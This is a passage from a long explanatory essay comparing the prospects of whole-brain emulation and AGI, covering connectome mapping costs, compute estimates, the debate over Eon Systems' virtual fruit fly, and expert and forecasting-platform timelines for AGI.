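| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | About 80% of the brain | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | Eye control and swimming with moving scenery |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Tens of thousands of neurons | Complete | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
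| Mouse | 70 million | About a million neurons | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Tiny areas, in patients | 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain | Human-sized but very crude |

The worm *C. elegans* is the most discouraging case. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, and a model of its 300 neurons would fit easily on a home computer, but nobody has emulated it. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons attributes this to a lack of data. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second and twists its body into loops, so software loses track of which neuron is which.

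The worm's wiring also explained less than people had hoped. One group activated neurons in the worm's head and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently from what the connectome predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that spread outside the synapses. BAAIWorm, a detailed 2024 model, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons and a body, and it can zigzag towards a chemical. It doesn't reproduce most of the worm's other behaviour, such as learning to avoid smells it associates with illness.

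Another approach trains an ordinary neural network to predict the worm's brain activity without modeling the underlying biology. Networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict about 20 time steps ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues report that predicting 180 steps would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, if the trend continued.

### The cost of a connectome

Mapping the wiring between neurons has progressed the most. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent projects in small animals cost about $100 per neuron. The table shows how much further the price would have to fall.

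| Connectome | Total cost | Neurons | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worm | About $5 million | 300 | $16,500 |
| Zebrafish larva, at recent prices | About $10 million | 100,000 | $100 |
| Mouse, on a $1 billion budget | $1 billion | 70 million | $14 |
| Human, on a $100 billion budget | $100 billion | 86 billion | $1.20 |
| Human, on a $1 billion budget | $1 billion | 86 billion | 1.2 cents |

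Mouse neurons are harder to trace than a fly's because they are bigger and have more branches. Schons says that checking the tracing of a single mouse neuron can take a person 40 hours or more and costs about $1,000. At that rate, checking the whole brain would cost $70 billion. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, gave a lower estimate of $7–21 billion for checking, plus $200–300 million for imaging.

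Since then Google has released PATHFINDER, a program that Schons says cuts human checking by a factor of about 80. If that saving applied to the whole mouse brain, the cost would fall from $1,000 to $12.50 per neuron, or $875 million in total. The Wellcome Trust's imaging costs would bring this to about $1.1–1.2 billion, so a $1 billion mouse connectome is no longer far-fetched.

Two other techniques could lower the price further. Expansion microscopy soaks brain tissue in a polymer that swells to as much as twenty times its original size, so that cheaper light microscopes can resolve the synapses. The non-profit E11 Bio is developing protein "barcodes" that give neurons different colours, making them easier to tell apart. Schons thinks a first mouse connectome might take five years and cost only $100 million, though later in the same essay he puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions.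 MIT's McGovern Institute reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years.

The human figure is much less certain. Schons gets $100 billion by multiplying his mouse estimate by about a thousand, using current prices for microscopes and storage. He also expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions in total, which would require the connectome to cost less than $100 billion by then.

### How much computing an emulation needs

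Estimates of the computing power needed differ even within the same project. The report's companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives these figures for running a brain at normal speed.

| | Memory | Calculations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1–2 terabytes | 5–10 × 10^15 |
| Human | 1–3 petabytes (1 petabyte is 1,000 terabytes) | About 10^19 |

The full report's estimate for a mouse brain is only about 10^14 calculations a second, 50 to 100 times fewer than the website's figure. The report's estimate is based on 0.3 to 4 million calculations per neuron, while the website's works out to about 70 to 140 million. Most of the gap probably comes from how much detail each calculation includes. Simulating a neuron as a single point with one voltage takes far less computing than simulating it as several compartments, and the total also depends on how often the program updates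 each of the neuron's thousands of synapses.

For the same reason, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation gave a range, from about 10^18 calculations a second for simulating a human brain with simple spiking neurons to about 10^22 for including detailed electrical behaviour. Carlsmith's range is much lower because matching the brain's abilities might not require copying its parts.

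(The storage estimates differ too. The website gives 0.5 exabytes for images of a mouse brain, where an exabyte is a million terabytes, and the report gives 1 exabyte. At a resolution of 10 nanometres a mouse brain has about 4.5 × 10^17 points, so the two figures fit one and two bytes per point.)

Schons thinks a simple model of a mouse brain would need about 20 GPUs, the chips that also run most AI, and a human one about 20,000. The chips would spend most of their time moving data rather than calculating. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 GPUs, at 1/120 of normal speed. The model was far from a copy of a person's brain, because the researchers guessed the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, five to ten times too few. Their experiment shows that computers can already handle a network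 of that size, but copying a brain would still require biological data that is missing.

### Why learning is harder to copy than wiring

A connectome shows a brain at one moment. Making it destroys the tissue, so researchers can't image the same synapses again after the animal learns something. To reproduce learning, they would need to know how each type of synapse changes after different patterns of activity and in the presence of different chemicals. They could learn this from living brains, but no current method can follow every synapse in a working brain for days.

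An emulation would also have to track several kinds of change. Some alter a synapse for less than a second. Others last for hours or longer and depend on the cell making new proteins. Over days, neurons grow new connections and lose old ones. Sleep, hormones and drugs affect many of these processes. Most connectomes show few of the molecules involved. Expansion microscopy may help, because researchers can stain the expanded tissue for particular proteins.

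Mistakes in a learning rule can also build up. If an emulation strengthened a synapse by 1% too much every day, the synapse would be nearly 38 times too strong after a year (1.01^365). A real brain has ways to keep its synapses within limits, and the emulation would have to get those right as well. But learning rules probably vary less between people than wiring does, so researchers might be able to work out most of them once and reuse them, even though every new brain would need its own scan.

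An emulation with fixed connections could still react to what it saw and use what the original brain knew. It might hold a thought for a few seconds through continuing activity, but it couldn't form lasting memories or learn skills, not even the new movements that people with severe amnesia can often learn with practice. Byrnes sees the same limitation in language models with fixed weights.

Definitions of emulation differ on whether it must include learning. The minimum definition on Zanichelli and colleagues' website requires nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, different cell types and realistic timing, but not learning. Schons thinks any viable emulation must include changes in wiring. The first "whole-brain emulation" to be announced could therefore be unable to learn.

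### Eon's virtual fly

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, who runs the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, announced that his company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae and then eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the fly "a real uploaded animal" and claimed "91% behavior accuracy", but did not explain how Eon measured this.

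Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained what the company had built. The brain was a model of about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons that Philip Shiu and colleagues had based on the fly connectome and published in 2024. Shiu now leads engineering at Eon, owns shares in it, and co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation. The body was NeuroMechFly, a physics model with 87 joints that another group had made from X-ray scans of a real fly.

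The brain model and the virtual body exchanged information every 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touched sugar or collected dust, the program activated the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. It then ran the brain model for 15 milliseconds and read the activity of a few neurons that, in real flies, carry commands out of the brain.

| Neurons that the program read | Command to the body |
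|---|---|
| DNa01 and DNa02 | Turn |
| oDN1 | Walk forward |
| Antennal descending neurons | Clean the antennae |
| MN9 | Extend the mouthparts and feed |

Separate controllers, already trained to imitate the movements of real flies, turned these commands into steps and strokes. Each movement changed the body's surroundings, and the loop started again.

Eon said its engineers had chosen by hand how strongly each neuron affected the body, and had used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain. A second published model supplied the visual activity, but Eon called this activity somewhat "decorative" because it had little influence on what the fly did. The company also acknowledged that its simulation lacked hunger, hormones and learning, and Andregg said the fly couldn't form long-term memories.

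The main objection was that the body, rather than the brain model, produced most of the behavior. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, turn commands from the brain into coordinated leg movements, but Eon's model had none of these neurons. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script telling the fly to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. The brain model may have been doing something meaningful, but the video couldn't show that.

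Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in walking skills can turn even a badly timed signal into a convincing step. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, would compare the model's internal activity with a living fly's, for example by checking whether the model has the same internal compass. The word "upload" also suggests that a particular animal, with its own memories, has moved into a computer. Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees, but by that standard Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload, as is almost any model that uses real wiring data.

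In response to the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington published *The digital sphinx*, which describes a fly's body connected to a model of a worm's brain. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's neural activity into leg movements, and the fly walked. This was a good demonstration that realistic movement doesn't prove a realistic brain, but a less exact test of Eon's method. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon had also used reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon's own account describes hand-set connections and controllers trained by imitation. Reviewers of *The digital sphinx* also pointed out that Brunton's team hadn't tried a randomly wired brain, and that worms produce their own rhythms, which might help with walking.

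Shiu told The Transmitter that the Eon fly was not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it an "embodied model".

### A better test of the fly's wiring

Eon couldn't simulate the nerve cord because the connectome it used covered only the brain. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes a newer map of the connected brain and nerve cord of one adult fly. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used this map to build a model with 172,433 neurons. They kept the settings of Shiu's earlier model and didn't train the network.

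They placed it in the NeuroMechFly body and ran 20 virtual flies through nine arenas, with 32 odour sources behind various walls. For comparison, they rewired the brain at random but kept each neuron's number of connections and whether those connections excited or inhibited other neurons. They also disabled the mushroom body, a region involved in learning about smells.

| Version | Share of odour sources reached |
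|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Random rewiring | 18% |
| Mushroom body disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Recorded leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

This is much better evidence than Eon's video that the wiring matters, because the rewired fly usually failed despite having the same body. But it is a new preprint, and the body still had a lot of help. The leg neurons controlled walking through a fixed rule that allowed only forward steps.

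Before using the virtual body, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew. Seven behaved as expected. In a real fly's escape reflex, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers the jump partly through a direct electrical junction, which the connectome doesn't include. The model's signal got through only after the researchers added a connection by hand. When they stimulated one of the steering neurons in the virtual body, the fly turned away from the side the neuron is on, while a real fly turns towards it.

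The model could also learn, but only with a rule that the researchers supplied. When an odour arrived together with dopamine, the rule weakened certain synapses in the mushroom body, and the simulated fly began to avoid an odour it had previously approached. With the connectome exactly as measured, any odour activated about 68% of the cells that normally distinguish odours, compared with 5–10% in real flies. Training on one odour therefore weakened the response to a completely different odour just as much. Learning became mostly specific to one odour only after Minnick and colleagues reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. They knew which rule to use and how much activity to aim for only because biologists had spent decades studying living flies.

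### Whether emulation could come before AGI

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap treated emulation mainly as an engineering problem. They thought it required better scanning, automatic image processing, and a way to infer how neurons behave from how they look, but not a general theory of intelligence. They didn't claim to know how much biological detail an emulation would need, and researchers still don't know.

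The economist Robin Hanson argued that brain emulations could arrive before other human-level AI. An engineer can run an old program on a new computer by writing software that imitates the old machine, without understanding the program. Similarly, Hanson argued, someone could run a mind on a computer after learning how individual brain cells turn inputs into outputs. He made this case in a 1994 essay and at length in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, where he expected emulations within roughly a century.

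Hanson also thought ordinary AI was progressing slowly. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had moved towards human ability in the past twenty years, and a typical answer was 5–10% of the way. At that rate, getting all the way would take 200 to 400 years. The rapid improvement of general-purpose models since then has badly weakened this part of his case. His comparison with old software still makes sense, but it assumes that scientists know how the original machine works, and they don't yet know the brain's learning rules.

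In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a project to copy the brain might discover some of its methods before it could copy a whole brain. Other developers could then use those methods to build an AI that had the brain's learning power without human values. He thought such an AI could be more dangerous than either a faithful emulation or an AI designed from scratch, so efforts to speed up emulation might backfire.

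Some supporters of emulation hope for discoveries of this kind. One of Andregg's goals is to find the "intelligence algorithms" that evolution produced, and Schons wants to use emulations to find natural solutions that people can apply elsewhere. But the leading AI systems became highly capable without such discoveries, so Bostrom's scenario is only one way for AI to arrive before emulation.

The forecasts also suggest that AGI will come before human brain emulation. Schons thinks a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, his optimistic estimate is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s. He says the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, arriving between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. Even then, he expects a generic brain assembled from many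 people's data, not a copy of a particular person. In their AGI forecast, by contrast, Khoja and Hiscott gave an 80% chance of near-complete success on their test by the end of 2030.

Even if AGI arrives decades later than they forecast, it would still probably come before brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Much more money would help. Schons doubts that even advanced AI would speed up every step equally, because tissue still has to soak, swell and be imaged under a microscope. AI could take over most of the tracing and might design better experiments, but researchers would still want to test the whole process on mice before trusting it with a human brain.

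An early human emulation would also be expensive to run. If it needed 20,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each, it would cost $40,000 an hour, or 200 times as much as a consultant who charges $200 an hour. Cheaper chips and simpler neuron models would reduce the cost, but cheaper chips would help other AI too. Emulation could still come first if AGI proved much harder than expected, or if governments stopped AI development for decades and allowed brain research to continue.

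## What forecasts say about the order of arrival

Human brain emulation looks decades away, so the nearer question is how long AGI will take to follow the first superhuman narrow AI. Forecasts are useful mainly for estimating this gap, because narrow AI comes first almost by definition. Machines first beat people at something long ago, but if AGI requires every ability that people have, it will arrive only when a machine has mastered the last of them.

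### The earliest date and the latest

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose ten abilities each take an average of ten years to arrive. Suppose also that their waiting times are independent and exponentially distributed, which means that each ability has the same chance of arriving in any given month, however long people have already waited and whatever has happened to the other nine.

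While all ten are outstanding, the chance that something arrives is ten times the chance for any one of them, so the average wait for the first is 10/10 = 1 year. Nine abilities then remain, and the next takes 10/9 = 1.1 years on average. The waits get longer as fewer abilities remain, and the last one takes another ten years by itself. The expected date of the last arrival is

**10/10 + 10/9 + 10/8 + … + 10/1 ≈ 29 years**

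All the abilities in this example are equally hard, so the gap of 28 years comes only from waiting for all ten instead of any one. A stricter definition of AGI that required 100 abilities would widen the gap, with the first ability arriving after about five weeks and the last after about 52 years. A looser definition that required only nine of the ten would narrow it, because AGI would arrive after about 19 years instead of 29.

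The gap also depends on whether the abilities arrive independently. If all ten depended only on one breakthrough, they would arrive together. The middle row of the table assumes that a shared breakthrough takes five years on average, and that each ability then takes another five years on average, separately from the others.

| How the abilities are linked | First arrival | Last arrival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
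| Independent | 1 year | 29 years | 28 years |
| Half of the wait is shared | 5.5 years | 20 years | 14 years |
| All arrive together | 10 years | 10 years | None |

One ability, most obviously AI research, might also speed up the others. If it arrived first, after one year, and made the others come ten times as fast, the last ability would arrive after about 4 years.

The example is about which abilities AI gains, not which kind of system gains them. A general-purpose model can be the first system to beat people at something, so the argument implies that progress will be uneven, but not that it will come from specialised systems.

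### How closely AI abilities move together

*Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives some evidence on how strongly the abilities are linked. It checks whether about 17 tests rank AI models in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests rank the models identically, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 for all pairs of tests, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model that is good at mathematics therefore tends to be good at coding too.

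This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' overlapping results, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, partly because Epoch calculates the index from them.

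The correlations probably exaggerate how tightly the abilities are linked. Some of the tests cover models from 2019 to 2025, and a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any test. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children of different ages because both increase with age. Many pairs of tests also had few models in common.

Even if models' scores on different abilities were perfectly correlated, those abilities could reach human level years apart. Suppose every model's score at interpreting images matched the best models' coding score from five years earlier. The two tests would rank the models identically, but image interpretation would reach human level five years after coding. The correlations show that abilities rise together, but the gap depends on how far each one is from human level.

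Researchers also disagree about whether one number can summarize a model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large factor behind the scores and a second that barely stands out from noise. Models that score high on the second factor are good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and perhaps mathematics. The *ADELE technical blog* describes one 2023 study that found three factors and another that found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that don't cover enough kinds of ability.

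*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* puts human results on Epoch's single scale and finds that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI. One measure of difficulty can't describe such benchmarks, so the paper also includes a version with four separate skills. These benchmarks matter for forecasting when AGI will arrive, because the last ability AI gains may well be one that people find easy.

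The index doesn't measure the distance to AGI either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where the size of a point depends on the statistical model. A rise from 140 to 150 needn't be the same improvement as a rise from 130 to 140. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field, so the index can't show whether specialised models are ahead.

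### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest-running survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has collected forecasts since 2016 from people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It defines human-level AI in two ways. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* says that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asks respondents to consider whether this is feasible, not whether anyone has adopted it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. The second definition, full automation of labour, applies the same standard to every occupation.

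AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the researchers answered the survey in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the new dates and the earlier HLMI dates. *Thousand Authors*, a set of slides on the 2023 survey, gives the earlier dates for full automation. Each date is the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

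| Year of survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The gap between the two columns is strange because an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job. Zvi notes in *AI Impacts Survey* that the survey's designers were puzzled too. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no individual had to give inconsistent answers. One possible explanation is that people asked about "every task" picture typical tasks, while people asked about "every occupation" picture the job hardest to automate. If so, the first group isn't forecasting when the last task will be automated, and 2042 is too early even by the researchers' own beliefs.

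The forecasts for single tasks support this suspicion. In 2023, researchers expected 35 of 39 tasks to become feasible within ten years. Most of the exceptions were very hard. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives 22 years for proving theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish, and 27 years for solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. The second forecast points to 2050, three years after the survey's date for machines beating humans at every task. The two dates are inconsistent if mathematical research counts as a task, because "every task" would then include it.

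Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. Portfolio notes that people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list. The answers also predate two years of rapid progress.

### Forecasting platforms and panels

On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, a system counts as "weakly general" if it can meet four requirements:

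- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot competition
- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play.

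Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* also requires a single system, not several specialised programs joined together. In late October 2026 the median forecast was September 2027.

In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick said that AI had met every requirement for "weakly general" AI except the 1984 Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the three requirements already met to three different models, although the rules require one system to do everything. The date of "weakly general" AI may now depend on when a modern model learns to play the game.

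Metaculus's question about the "first general" system sets a harder test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, which copies the Metaculus rules, describes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and audio and try to expose the machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, so slow progress in robotics alone could delay the date. In late October 2026, the median forecast was November 2030, and forecasters gave a 25% chance of arrival by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036.

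Two older forecasts allow a fairly direct comparison of one requirement for a general system, passing a long, adversarial Turing test, with the full list. In October 2025, the median forecast for passing the test was May 2029, according to Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), while the median for the first general system was June 2033. The extra requirements added about four years to the median forecast.

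The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting events. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

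The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because these dates assume agreement before 2100, they are earlier than the unconditional medians would be. The experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

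The same panel also forecast progress on software tasks, using tests from METR, an organisation that rates such tasks by how long they take a human expert. The median expert expected an AI to succeed at least 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Experts therefore expect AGI about twenty years after this one skill.

| Forecast | What has to happen | 50% date |
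|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | One system meets four requirements | 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, software | 80% success on eight-hour tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus, first general | One system meets a harder list, including robotics | 2030 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, AGI | One system beats 90th-percentile professionals at most of their non-physical tasks | 2050, if before 2100 |
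| AI Impacts, full automation | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

These dates differ mostly because the forecasts use different definitions and come from different people, so averaging them would be meaningless. Still, forecasts that require more abilities tend to have later dates, as we would expect from the example with ten abilities.

Some forecasters expect the gap to be much shorter because they think AI will automate AI research early. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a milestone called the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The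 group's November update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", referring to a period in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

These forecasts cover a single field, and they imply early AGI only if progress in that field spreads quickly to others. Software research can run at the speed of computers, but training a robot or testing a drug still takes time in the physical world.

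### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several forecasts about single tasks came true much sooner than experts expected. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for predictions of the best AI scores by June 2025 on three benchmarks. Experts gave these chances to the results that AI actually achieved:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 21.4% |
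| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 25% |
| QuaLITY | Understanding long texts | 43.5% |

Superforecasters underestimated progress even more. In a separate study of biological risk, most experts thought AI wouldn't cross an important threshold until 2030, but it had done so by early 2025. The panel's forecast for software also looked cautious before the survey had closed. The median expert expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on 8 May.

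Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recounts that the statistician Nate Silver predicted AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. The institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters on its benchmark, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Its author works with a company that builds such systems, but he cautions that the recent tournaments were more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

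Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best AI forecasters are usually specialised systems from start-ups, and that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. Chess engines had a much longer lead over general-purpose models. If a six-month lead becomes typical, being first will matter less to the makers of narrow systems.

Forecasters have also been too optimistic. Brin's and Musk's predictions about self-driving cars were years too early. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median forecast of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than the one from early 2020. The question was still open after that date. By June 2026 the Metaculus median had moved to June 2028, and four months later it was September 2027.

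The forecast for the first general system has been just as unsteady. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) gave a median of April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 that October, and November 2030 a year later. Changes this large suggest that forecasters are reacting strongly to recent news, so a difference of two or three years between forecasts of general AI shouldn't carry much weight. The errors on single benchmarks are only weak evidence that AGI will also come sooner than experts predict, because AI could improve quickly at most tasks and still lack one ability that AGI requires.

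### Forecasts about how the AI will work

Most of these forecasts don't specify how the AI will work, so they don't show whether the first AGI will be human-like. A brain emulation, a brain-like learning system or a larger language model could all satisfy the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. HLMI might not even require a general system, because its definition refers to "machines" in the plural. A collection of narrow systems could qualify if together they covered every task.

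Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) asks about emulation directly. It resolves as "yes" if a functioning, lasting and sane emulated human arrives before any other AI that matches most or all core human mental abilities. The question has no winner if neither arrives before 2060, so the forecast leaves out futures in which both take longer. In October 2025, the forecast was 1%, based on 434 forecasters. The median date for a complete human brain emulation was November 2073, with a 25% chance by 2042 and a 75% chance only by 2207.

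In October 2026, forecasters on two related Metaculus questions gave a 0.5% chance of mind uploading before AGI and a 4.5% chance that it would have happened within five years after AGI. Fewer than 100 people had answered each question, and they have little incentive to refine forecasts that may take decades to resolve. But the forecasts are consistent with the cost estimates for emulation, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at mental work.

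A low chance of emulation is little evidence about the brain-like AGI that Byrnes expects, because its builders would copy the brain's learning methods without scanning anyone's brain. The closest evidence is a small survey of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training.

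| Cybernews question | Answer | Share of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| When will AGI arrive? | It already exists | 22.3% |
| | Within two years | 24.3% |
| | In three to five years | 19.4% |
| What does it require? | A fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
| | Current methods may be enough | 26.2% |
| | Current methods are enough | 19.4% |

About 66% of the researchers thought AGI existed or would arrive within five years, and 52% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. These add up to 118%, so at least 18% held both views. Like Alexander, they don't take the need for a breakthrough as proof that AGI is far away, though some of them may think the breakthrough has already happened. A new method could come from neuroscience or, like the transformer, from engineering, and the survey's answers don't distinguish between the two.

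## What these systems are like

Most forecasts don't specify how the first AGI will work, but some of its attributes would hardly depend on its design. Anyone with access to a program can copy it exactly, whether it plays chess or emulates a brain, and better chips usually make it run faster. Other attributes come from how a system learned, so they vary more between kinds of AI.

### Speed, copying and memory

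AI systems can do some tasks much faster than people. People speak at two or three words a second, while a large language model can often write dozens. AlphaZero fitted many human lifetimes of chess practice into nine hours. Comparing finished work like this is more useful than comparing hardware speeds. A computer chip goes through billions of cycles a second and a nerve cell rarely fires more than a few hundred times, but that ratio exaggerates the difference in thinking speed because the brain's neurons all work at once.

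Copying may matter more than speed. It takes over a decade to train a surgeon, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. Once a developer has trained a network, a computer can copy its weights in minutes, and every copy has the same skills and faults. Waymo's November recalls covered its whole driverless fleet, since a fault in shared software affects every car that runs it. One update can also repair every copy, if it works.

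During training, copies can pool what they learn. Each copy works through different examples and calculates how it would change every weight. The training program averages these changes and applies the result to all the copies. If one copy calculates that a weight should rise by 0.04 and another calculates 0.02, both raise it by 0.03. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, contrasts this with people, who pass on knowledge mostly through words. A sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits of information, while copies of a large network can exchange billions of numbers at every step.

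This advantage mostly ends when training ends. Two copies of a language model talking to different users learn nothing from each other unless the developer later trains the model on those conversations.

Some language models can also take in about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, the length of several long novels. As the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache point out in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), all the earlier text is equally available to the model's attention mechanism, however far back it is. People can usually hold only three or four things in mind. But a model can still miss a detail in a document it has available, and working memory was among GPT-5's weaknesses on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

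### Jagged capability

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment in which some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group could use GPT-4 and the others worked without it. On a set of 18 tasks about developing and marketing a new shoe, those with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. On another task, which asked for business advice based on a spreadsheet and interview notes, about 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those who had it.

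The researchers had designed that last task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The experiment therefore shows that such tasks existed, but not how common they were. It also suggests that skilled professionals couldn't reliably tell when to ignore the AI.

GPT-4 is long out of date, but later models have been uneven too. In 2025, Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, got only 13% of the answers right, compared with 89% for people. Similarly, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly solved the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but the best models could do almost nothing in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize released them. Six months later GPT-6 Astra did far better in those games, so a weakness in one model is poor evidence that the next will share it.

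Feedback explains part of the pattern. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) describes research finding that weather forecasters and chess masters develop real expertise, but stockbrokers and clinical psychologists mostly don't, because they seldom find out quickly and clearly whether they were right. Language models have a similar advantage in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check millions of attempts. Feedback doesn't explain the trouble with clocks, since a computer can easily score those answers too. Developers may not have trained the models on many clocks.

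The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence is many separate abilities, not a single scale on which machines could pass us. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, and a calculator beats any mathematician at arithmetic, but neither is smarter than a person overall. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless and that no single machine would ever outperform people at everything they do.

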